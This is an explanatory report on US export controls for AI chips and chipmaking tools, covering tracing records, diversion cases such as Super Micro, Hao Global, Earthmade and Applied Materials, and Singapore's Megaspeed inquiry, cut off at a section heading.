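# How export-controlled AI chips, chipmaking tools and materials evade procurement tracing

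## What is controlled, and what does tracing a purchase involve?

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods may leave a country, where they may go and who may have them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most capable AI chips, which data centres use by the thousand to train and run AI models, and to the machines that make such chips. The main target is China, which also controls exports of several minerals that chipmakers need. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the controlled AI chips.

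Some of these goods still reach barred buyers. *Diversion* is the movement of a controlled good to a user, use or place that its export rules do not allow. Governments and sellers try to detect it through *procurement tracing*, which is following a good from its maker to its final user through records, checks on buyers, inspections or signals from the good itself. How far a good can be traced depends on what the law requires of each seller and on who keeps which records.

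### The legal terms

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods with military uses under the Export Administration Regulations. An *export licence* is permission from BIS to send a particular good to a particular recipient. Most goods don't need one, and whether a chip does depends on how powerful it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS decides each application under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review.

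The *end user* is whoever finally operates the good. That may be a different firm from the purchaser, who pays, and from the consignees, who take delivery along the way. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that a December 2024 rule brings some foreign-made chipmaking tools under US control if certain blacklisted firms fill any of these roles. The *end use* is what the good does once it is running, such as ranking products for an online shop or training a language model. A *re-export* is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an *in-country transfer* is a change of hands or of use inside one foreign country. BIS can require a licence for either, as it can for a shipment from the United States.

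The *Entity List* names foreign parties that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspects of illegal activity or regards as a threat to national security, and a seller needs a licence to supply any of them. Because the list works by name, some listed companies have got round it by forming affiliates under other names, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). In September 2025 BIS tried to close that gap with the Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed parties, but it suspended the rule within two months, during trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, so in December 2026 ownership by a listed firm does not by itself trigger a licence requirement.

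AI chips are subject to a stricter test, based on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS's Country Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself operates. Sales to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore need a licence. After the policy changes of 2025, some sellers doubted that this rule still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed it in guidance of 31 May 2026.

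### Why the rules follow a chip after its first sale

Unlike most countries' export laws, the American one also applies to goods outside the country. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* lists four grounds on which the United States claims authority over a good: it originated in the United States, was shipped from there, contains more than a minimal share of American content (25% in general, 10% for sanctioned destinations), or is the "direct product" of certain American technology or production equipment. The last ground, the *foreign direct product rule*, matters most for chips because it can cover those that have never been in the United States, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all of Nvidia's.

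American export controls can cover goods made abroad, as a case from June 2026 shows. Two German subsidiaries of Bosch, the engineering company, made sensors and automotive software in German plants that relied on equipment derived from American technology. BIS held that Bosch knew the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users, and that the goods therefore needed American licences. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the civil penalty was about $36 million. Bosch had disclosed the sales itself, and the Justice Department declined to bring criminal charges.

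The same logic covers every later owner. American agencies sum it up as "the law follows the goods", a phrase that *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes in explaining who is liable after a resale. A foreign reseller that has never dealt with an American firm still needs a licence wherever an American exporter would. BIS can fine the reseller directly, but a criminal case requires an indictment and usually extradition. Washington can most easily reach the original designer or server builder, but that firm is liable for a later diversion only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller intended one.

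### The chip rules since 2022

BIS announced the first rules on 7 October 2022. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) quotes their stated purpose, which was to limit China's ability to build advanced military systems, improve its military decision-making and commit human rights abuses. Designers responded with chips that fell just below the limits. A year later BIS tightened the limits in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and adopted a test of performance density, which is roughly computing power relative to the chip's size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been using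 third countries for *transshipment*, which means sending goods through one country on the way to another.

Controls have since been both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with three tiers of countries. In April the Trump administration required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay under the 2023 limits and sell in China. Nvidia at first expected a charge of about $5.5 billion, and in May it reported one of $4.5 billion. Also in May, the administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before most of the rule's requirements took effect. By July the government had said it would grant the H20 licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it a share of the revenue.

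In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. The final recipient must run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on its own customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must also examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a news item reposted by Head Topics, cites House Foreign Affairs Committee figures that put approvals for Chinese companies at nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved chips may not all have been delivered,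 but with approvals on this scale, the presence of an advanced American chip in China is no longer evidence of diversion on its own.

The newest change is the largest since 2023. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect the same day. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as carrying a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add further countries. The Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reported in July 2025 that an early draft covered only Malaysia and Thailand. For the sixteen months between that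 report and the rule, a company in any of the five countries could generally buy without a licence if it had no Chinese or other restricted parent. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the text.

The rule's other main part concerns computing power that customers rent over a network. A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre imports nothing. Sellers now need a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Capacity at linked sites counts towards the same total. Systems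 that only recommend products or content are exempt. Data centres that already served such customers above this level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Twelve million TPP is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by a TechCrunch calculation that appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That gives a handy conversion to the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), which expresses computing capacity as the number of H100s that would supply it:

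H100e ≈ total TPP ÷ 16,000

The H100e unit does not account for memory. An H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same processing speed as an H100, although it has more memory and does some work faster.

Since 2023 the rules have required a licence for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters. BIS now states that those words always covered not only deliveries to such a company but also any data centre where the company was the indirect purchaser or rented over half of the computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises firms that read the words more narrowly to disclose their violations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some rental deals that the parties thought were lawful were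 violations, so any count of past diversion depends in part on whether its reading is correct.

### From designer to data centre

Avellar and Grunewald describe how Nvidia's chips reach their users. Some customers buy directly from the designer. Others buy from a server builder, such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which installs the chips in complete machines. Many buy through distributors, large wholesalers that seldom deal with end users and instead sell to resellers. There are only a few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but many resellers around the world, most of them small. Distributors can buy from designers or server builders, so there are four routes in total.

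| Route to the user | Who deals with the user | Who holds the sales records |
|---|---|---|
| Designer → user | Designer | Designer has the full sale |
| Designer → server builder → user | Server builder | Designer's records end at the builder; the builder has the user's order |
| Designer → distributor → reseller → user | Reseller | Each firm has its own purchase and its own sale |
| Designer → server builder → distributor → reseller → user | Reseller | As above, with one more firm in the chain |

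Each sale produces a purchase order, an invoice and usually a statement from the customer about who will use the goods and for what. The carrier keeps tracking data and issues an air waybill or a bill of lading, which identifies the contents and the parties. Warehouses log what arrives. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter must also file the shipment's details electronically with the government. BIS and the customs service can consult those filings, but the public cannot. A later re-export from Singapore to Thailand generates no such American filing.

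No one holds all the records needed to trace a purchase. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these show the total a customer has received over time, not what is in its racks today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. One authorisation scheme required approved data centres to keep such logs and report twice a year, but the rule of November 2026 abolished it. Other governments may hold some of the records. According to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*, Malaysia has since July 2025 required a permit for any high-performance American AI chip that leaves or passes through the country.

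### Four questions about one purchase

Avellar and Grunewald sort the methods of checking into three groups, for location, user and use. It helps to split the user in two, since a buyer's name and a buyer's owner rest on different evidence and engage different rules. Tracing may then establish four things:

- **Who bought the good.** Orders, invoices and identity checks answer this, and the Entity List makes it matter.
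- **Who owns the buyer.** The evidence is in company registers and corporate filings, sometimes several layers up. The headquarters test depends on it.
- **Where the good is.** Transport papers cover the journey. After delivery only an inspection, an inventory or a signal from the chip, the idea behind the Chip Security Act, can tell.
- **What it is used for.** Here the evidence is the customer's declared purpose, its line of business and, for a data centre, its own list of clients.

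In a hypothetical and entirely lawful sale, a data-centre company in Kuala Lumpur orders 100 servers from a local reseller in December 2026. Each server has eight H100s, for a total of 800 H100e. The reseller orders the servers from a distributor, and the distributor orders them from a server builder in California, which will export them.

The builder wants to know who the buyer is, so the reseller sends it the order and a signed end-user statement. The buyer's name is not on the Entity List, and the company has run data centres for years, so the order fits its business. Malaysian company filings show that a family in Penang owns it through a holding company. No parent has its headquarters in China, so the headquarters test does not apply. The sale still needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five countries and the buyer is not American. BIS grants one for this recipient and this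 quantity.

The next step is to establish where the machines went. The builder files an export declaration, the airline issues a waybill, and the data centre records 100 machines and their serial numbers on arrival. Anyone with all three documents can match them against the licence.

Last, the builder checks how the servers will be used. The company says it will rent them to Malaysian banks and hospitals. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, exporters must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its own customers, including who owns them. If a data centre refuses, the exporter has a red flag to resolve before it ships. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads a refusal as also creating a presumption that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The Kuala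 Lumpur company hands over its records. The builder tells the company that a later switch to a restricted use would need BIS's permission, then ships the servers.

Suppose that two years later the banks leave and a developer headquartered in Beijing rents all 100 servers. The buyer, its owners and the address have not changed, and every document from the original sale is still accurate. But 800 H100e is above the threshold of about 750, so the data centre now needs a licence. Only checking its customers again would reveal this.

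## How have controlled AI chips reached barred buyers?

Most court cases about diverted chips begin with a false document, unlike the Kuala Lumpur example, where every document was true and the problem arose later with a new tenant. An *evader* (a buyer, broker or insider who arranges diversion) gives the supplier the name of an acceptable customer, takes delivery in a country where delivery needs no licence, and sends the machines on to China. American prosecutors have charged people over such schemes, worth from a few million dollars to $2.5 billion.

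Much of what follows is allegation. Alan Hao Hsu in Texas and Ting-Wei Sun in New York have admitted their own parts by pleading guilty. For most of the other defendants, this section relies on indictments and complaints, which set out what prosecutors believe they can prove.

### Where the checks failed

The purchase usually goes through a *front company*, a firm that buys in its own name to hide the real buyer. Hsu used Hao Global, of Sugar Land, Texas. He founded it in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when it began ordering Nvidia H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. It worked from a vacant office suite and gave a fake address. The seller should have caught this in its know-your-customer check, since a firm with almost no assets doesn't ordinarily buy millions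 of dollars' worth of AI chips. But both companies were American, so the sale was not an export and no official reviewed it.

Next the goods have to leave the country. Hsu's shipping papers listed adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers in New Jersey replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The check at this stage is the export declaration, which the exporter writes, so a false one goes undetected unless an officer opens the box.

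The third stage is transit. Hsu routed goods through Singapore and Malaysia, and other defendants allegedly used Thailand as well. Before the rule of November 2026, companies in these countries could generally buy without a licence, so BIS did not examine the customer before the goods left, and no American filing recorded the unlicensed shipment onward to China. The remaining check was a visit after delivery to see whether the machines were at the location given in the paperwork. The new rule adds a government check before goods are shipped along the route these schemes relied on, though a false end user could still get through if BIS believed the application.

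### Resale inside China

Once a server is in China, the seller's records show a different destination, and court papers rarely identify who finally runs it. Journalists found out more about this stage than prosecutors did. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal described a student who was paid about $100 per chip to carry six Nvidia chips from Singapore to China in his luggage. It also counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online. A month later, a trader in Shenzhen's electronics markets told the New York Times about customers who ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another trader showed the reporters messages about a $103 million delivery of servers with more than 2,000 H100s.

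Public tenders identify some of the final users. In April 2024 Reuters reported that ten Chinese organisations had acquired advanced Nvidia chips after the rules tightened in November 2023. The chips were inside servers from Super Micro, Dell and the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte, and the sellers were little-known Chinese retailers. Reuters could not tell whether the retailers were selling stock that had entered China lawfully before the change, which a tender document alone doesn't show.

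All these reports describe the market of 2024, before Washington licensed large sales of the H200 to China.

### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment refers only to a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Super Micro has confirmed that it is that company. The company is not a defendant.

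The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged scheme in which Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a licence.

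Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, though prosecutors do not claim that all of them reached China. Their firmest figure for diversion is at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers, allegedly sent there between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment mentions H100 and H200 chips, as well as B200 chips, which are from a newer and more powerful generation. At the price of H100 servers in the Earthmade case, described below, $510 million would buy about 1,800 machines, or eighteen times the hypothetical order from Kuala Lumpur. B200 servers cost more, so the real number was probably lower.

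Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which works from the indictment, reports that as Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Comparing purchases with floor space is a sensible test, but the people under suspicion could supply the evidence for it.

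According to the Justice Department, the defendants set out thousands of non-working copies of Super Micro's servers where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors visited one warehouse in August 2025, and some of the same copies were on display again when the Commerce Department came to check Company-1's purchases that December. Before the December visit, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the copies and packed them in the manufacturer's boxes, while a surveillance camera recorded them. Prosecutors also accuse Sun of lying to the Commerce officer during the visit. The Justice Department calls all this an "attempt" to pass the inspection and doesn't disclose whether the officer was deceived or what first led investigators to the three men.

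Company-1 therefore faced four checks: the statement that it was the end user, the compliance holds, the company's audits and the government's visit. An insider could interfere with the first three. The government's visit was independent, but the host could mislead a visitor who only counted boxes and read stickers by controlling what was on display.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors, who have not published its terms. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Liaw denies the charges and is free on a $5 million bond. In June, the court moved his trial to March 2027 because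 Super Micro's answer to a grand jury subpoena could produce documents that help the defence, according to Rubenfeld (2026) in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* still gives the earlier date of 2 November 2026. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea.

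Super Micro presents itself as a victim of the scheme. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that he was "deeply saddened and shocked", and the company cut its ties with all three men. In August 2026 the company announced that a later review by independent directors had found that its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior manager until March. Shareholders are suing the company, alleging that it concealed how much it depended on illicit sales to China.

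The final users are still disputed. Tom's Hardware relays a claim that Company-1 was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving them.

### Smaller American cases

Hsu's case was the first conviction for diverting AI hardware, according to the US attorney in Houston, whose office ran it as Operation Gatekeeper. Hao Global bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips and paid $53 million, which came in wire transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China, including a logistics firm in Hong Kong. Prosecutors say about $50 million worth of chips reached China and that they kept roughly $100 million more from getting there. Commerce Department agents had stopped 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, three months after Hsu's first shipment left for Singapore. Hsu shipped the goods even though he had acknowledged in writing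 that they could not leave the country without a licence, and that acknowledgement made it easier to prove what he knew.

The relabelling in New Jersey is part of a linked investigation. In May 2025 an undercover agent watched the workers at the warehouse, and a day later federal agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, of New York, with hiring the workers. They charged Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia company with a Beijing owner, with helping to recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips and telling them not to reveal where the goods were going. Both men were in custody when the charges became public in December 2025.

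Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, was a front company that had never handled a property sale. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* explains that Brian Raymond, an Alabama distributor, lawfully acquired Nvidia chips and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and then sold them to Janford. The alleged route then ran through Thailand and Malaysia, according to SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025). Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 and traced $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. The Justice Department said then that two of four planned exports had gone through, with 400 A100 chips, and that agents had disrupted the other two. The original supplier's own check could not reach Janford because the supplier had sold to a real distributor, who then sold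 to the front company.

In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, with using ALX Solutions to export H100s and other Nvidia processors. ALX was a small company in El Monte, California, founded soon after the first chip rules of October 2022. It had made at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. Investigators noticed that the forwarders had not paid for the goods. Companies in Hong Kong and China had sent the money, including $1 million in a single transfer.

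One order failed before delivery. In October 2023 Matthew Kelly and two others, Zheng and English, were allegedly working to get servers to China in the names of Thai companies, and English ordered 750 of them for about $170 million. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*, 600 of the servers contained a controlled chip. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* matches the model number in the court papers to a Super Micro server. By February 2024 the purchase had failed. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Super Micro alerted federal agents. So the same supplier whose controls allegedly failed with Company-1 appears to have helped stop a large order from outsiders, who had to persuade the compliance staff and could not overrule them.

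The most recent case involves Earthmade Computer, a company in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Agents arrested its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026, and he faces charges of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 he bought more than $300 million worth of servers with A100 and H100 chips, said the users were in Malaysia and Singapore, and sent the servers on to China. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) adds that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in the first ten months of 2024. Payments that large need an explanation, because shipping companies normally charge their customers rather than pay them.

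Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) summarises the indictment's account of one Earthmade order. Lui ordered 27 H100 servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them leaving the Los Angeles area for Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of his alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If the email is genuine, someone in Malaysia's government had the true destination in writing while American records still listed Kuala Lumpur. The price was about $35,000 a chip if each server held the usual eight. The difference between that and the roughly $50,000 a chip in the Shenzhen trader's 2024 deal gives a rough idea of the margin a middleman could hope for.

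| Case | Sum | Nvidia chips | Evidence or event that exposed or stopped it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5bn sold to Company-1; at least $510m allegedly diverted | H100, H200, B200 | Camera footage, messages; first lead not public | Sun admitted guilt; Liaw denies it, trial due March 2027; Chang a fugitive at Sun's plea |
| Hao Global (Gatekeeper) | $160.8m bought or sought; about $50m reached China | H100, H200 | Stopped shipment, wires tied to China | Admitted |
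| Gong and Yuan | Over $30m seized | Not specified | Undercover agent | Alleged; charges public December 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | $3.89m in wires | A100, H100, H200 | Wires from China, disrupted exports | Alleged; charged November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | H100 and others | Export and payment records | Alleged; charged August 2025 |
| Thai-customer order | $170m, never delivered | In 600 of 750 servers | Tip from Nvidia and Super Micro | Alleged; charged March 2026 |
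| Earthmade | Over $300m | A100, H100 | Bank records, emails | Alleged; arrest October 2026 |

Details about payments recur in this evidence more often than details about the chips. In the Hao Global, Janford, ALX and Earthmade cases, the payment came from a firm or country that did not match the customer on the paperwork. Banks hold that information, but a chip designer or server builder at the start of the chain sees only the payment from its direct customer.

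### Megaspeed and the investigations in Singapore

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud-computing company and Nvidia customer, has subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put it on its trade blacklist. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports the US allegation that the company diverted advanced AI chips to China. No court has tested the allegation, and a listing is an administrative decision that needs far less proof than a conviction.

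The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) dates the government's inquiry to February 2025 and describes the suspected offence as false declarations in the purchase of servers. The companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police are investigating whether the servers then went somewhere else, contrary to the buyers' declarations. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police need an offence under local law, and lying to a supplier can be one.

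CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the American inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024. Singapore learned of it only on 24 June 2025, when BIS inspectors came to check Megaspeed's goods. By then the two governments had been investigating the company separately for about four months. Singapore also complains that Super Micro has given it little help, and that the American authorities have given it little help in securing the company's cooperation. Super Micro says that it has answered every request and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?*

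In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang, a former chief executive of Megaspeed, had committed offences over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning to Singapore. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls a smear. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Its inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people continues. None of the six has been in the country since the inquiry began, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*.

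Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, the company says it takes export controls "extremely seriously", cooperated with BIS and has hired an American law firm to count all its chips. It had earlier said that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities, and by Nvidia, found no illicit transfers. The count would be better evidence than anything either side has published so far, if someone independent can match serial numbers to working machines. Nvidia's clearance is harder to weigh because Nvidia said on 8 November 2026 that it was examining whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had reportedly had a relationship with Alice Huang.

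In a separate case, Singapore charged three men in early 2025 with fraud by false representation over servers that may have contained controlled Nvidia chips. Hsiao (2026), in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, reports that by July 2026 the case had grown to four people and four companies, and that the charges, which remain allegations, included money laundering.

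### What Nvidia has said

Nvidia's public position has shifted as the cases accumulated. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Prosecutors now place the $510 million batch in the weeks around that remark. In December 2025 the company still called reports of elaborate smuggling far-fetched, although it also said that it followed up any tip, according to Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech*, published after the indictment. Sun helped prepare the replicas for the Commerce Department's visit that same month.

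Nvidia's emphasis changed after Lui's arrest. A company spokesperson called smuggling "a losing proposition, legally, economically, and technically" and pointed to prosecutions that came from Nvidia's work with the police, according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. The tip about the Thai order supports the claim that Nvidia cooperates with the police. The economic claim is doubtful, because the only smugglers whose results anyone can see are the ones prosecutors caught.

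### What prosecutions cannot show

Each American case involves something within reach of an American court, such as a resident of California, a company in Florida or a server assembled in the United States. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors stress that payments passed through banks in New York. A reseller in Malaysia that buys Taiwanese-built servers from a distributor in Singapore and sells them to Shenzhen may have no such link to the United States. Four of the seven cases in the table used a front company or small dealer on American soil. Evaders may favour that arrangement, or prosecutors may find it easiest to reach, and the cases don't show which. Taiwan's indictment of nine people over B300 chips, a later model than any in the American cases, suggests that a good deal of evasion happens outside the American cases.

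The cases also become public long after the alleged conduct. The Thai order dates from October 2023, but the charges were not brought until March 2026. Earthmade's alleged shipments ended in 2024, almost two years before the arrest. A scheme that began this summer may not reach a courtroom until 2028, so the known cases reveal little yet about whether evaders have changed their methods since the rules changed.

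These sums can't be added into a meaningful total because they measure different things. One is the value of sales to a suspected front company, another is the value of chips that somebody tried to buy, and a third is a series of bank transfers. No chips were delivered under the $170 million order. Estimates of how many chips get through need other evidence.

Prosecutors offer even less information about how the chips were used in China. An export offence is complete when the goods leave without a licence, so prosecutors don't have to prove who used them. In the Hsu case they declined to speculate about whether a foreign government was involved or how the buyers used the hardware. The Los Angeles Times names the Chinese government as Lui's customer, while Kovar's summary of the Justice Department's announcement mentions only China. That difference matters a great deal because the policy is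 meant to keep computing power away from the Chinese military, but a conviction could leave it unresolved.

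## How do chipmaking tools, foundry output and minerals get past controls?

Controlled goods differ in how easily they can be moved, used and traced. An AI server is small enough to repack in a plain box and works as well in one country as in another. An advanced lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, fills a room and needs its maker's engineers for years after the sale. A pressure sensor for the same factory fits in a pocket, and local distributors stock it. A bar of gallium has no serial number, and once a refinery melts it with other gallium, nobody can tell which plant it came from.

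The facts are firmer in the tool cases than in the server indictments, because most of the tool cases ended in settlements or guilty pleas. In the two tool cases that BIS has documented most fully, nobody hid the customer.

### Machines in known factories

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, as Ball (2025) told a House subcommittee. ASML therefore knows every original buyer, and those buyers continue to need its parts, software and repairs. Makers of other chipmaking machines have a few rivals, but their customers depend on them in much the same way. The US government used that dependence in October 2022, when it barred US citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. American toolmakers pulled engineers out of some of those factories within days.

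Many complaints in Washington about chipmaking tools concern lawful sales. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that witnesses blamed gaps in allies' controls as well as weak enforcement and understaffing at BIS. A Chinese factory that buys a foreign machine no government restricts has not evaded any controls. But such sales put pressure on the companies that are restricted, and that pressure appears throughout the largest tool case so far.

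Applied Materials, a Californian toolmaker, began supplying SMIC, China's leading *foundry*, in 2000. A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, SMIC bought 180 of Applied's machines between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, or nearly $8 million each. All went into SMIC's factories in China and many still run there, which is more than investigators can usually establish about the same number of AI servers.

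On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain equipment, because of the risk of military use. SMIC went on the Entity List that December. The equipment was ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied had built their core modules in Massachusetts and shipped them straight to China. Since the spring it had been planning a route through South Korea in case of restrictions, and the day after the letter arrived a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. Under the plan, workers in Massachusetts would build part of each machine after SMIC ordered it, then send the unfinished modules and nearly all the remaining parts to an Applied subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary would finish and test the equipment and ship it to SMIC.

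Applied's trade staff believed that the Korean work "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign goods. Customs officers use that test to decide where an import comes from, but it isn't in the export regulations. The staff also relied on the rule that exempts foreign-made goods with little controlled American content from those regulations. BIS answered that the rule didn't apply, because finishing an American machine in Korea with parts shipped from America doesn't make it foreign-made.

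Applied's own software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever a shipment satisfied their mistaken checklist. They had commercial reasons to hurry, as implanter sales to SMIC brought in $112 million to $150 million a year, and a manager wrote in January 2021 that competitors were "knocking on their door". While its licence applications were still pending, Applied shipped the equipment for 54 implanters and tried to ship two more, together worth about $126 million.

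Applied admitted the conduct and agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million. BIS (2026) said this was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, and that the compliance staff and executives responsible had left the company. Applied must also complete two audits or risk losing its export privileges for three years.

SMIC ordered each of those machines, so tracing any of them would have immediately identified the right end user. The dispute was over whether American law still covered a machine finished in Korea, a question that checking serial numbers or visiting sites cannot settle.

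### Parts and software

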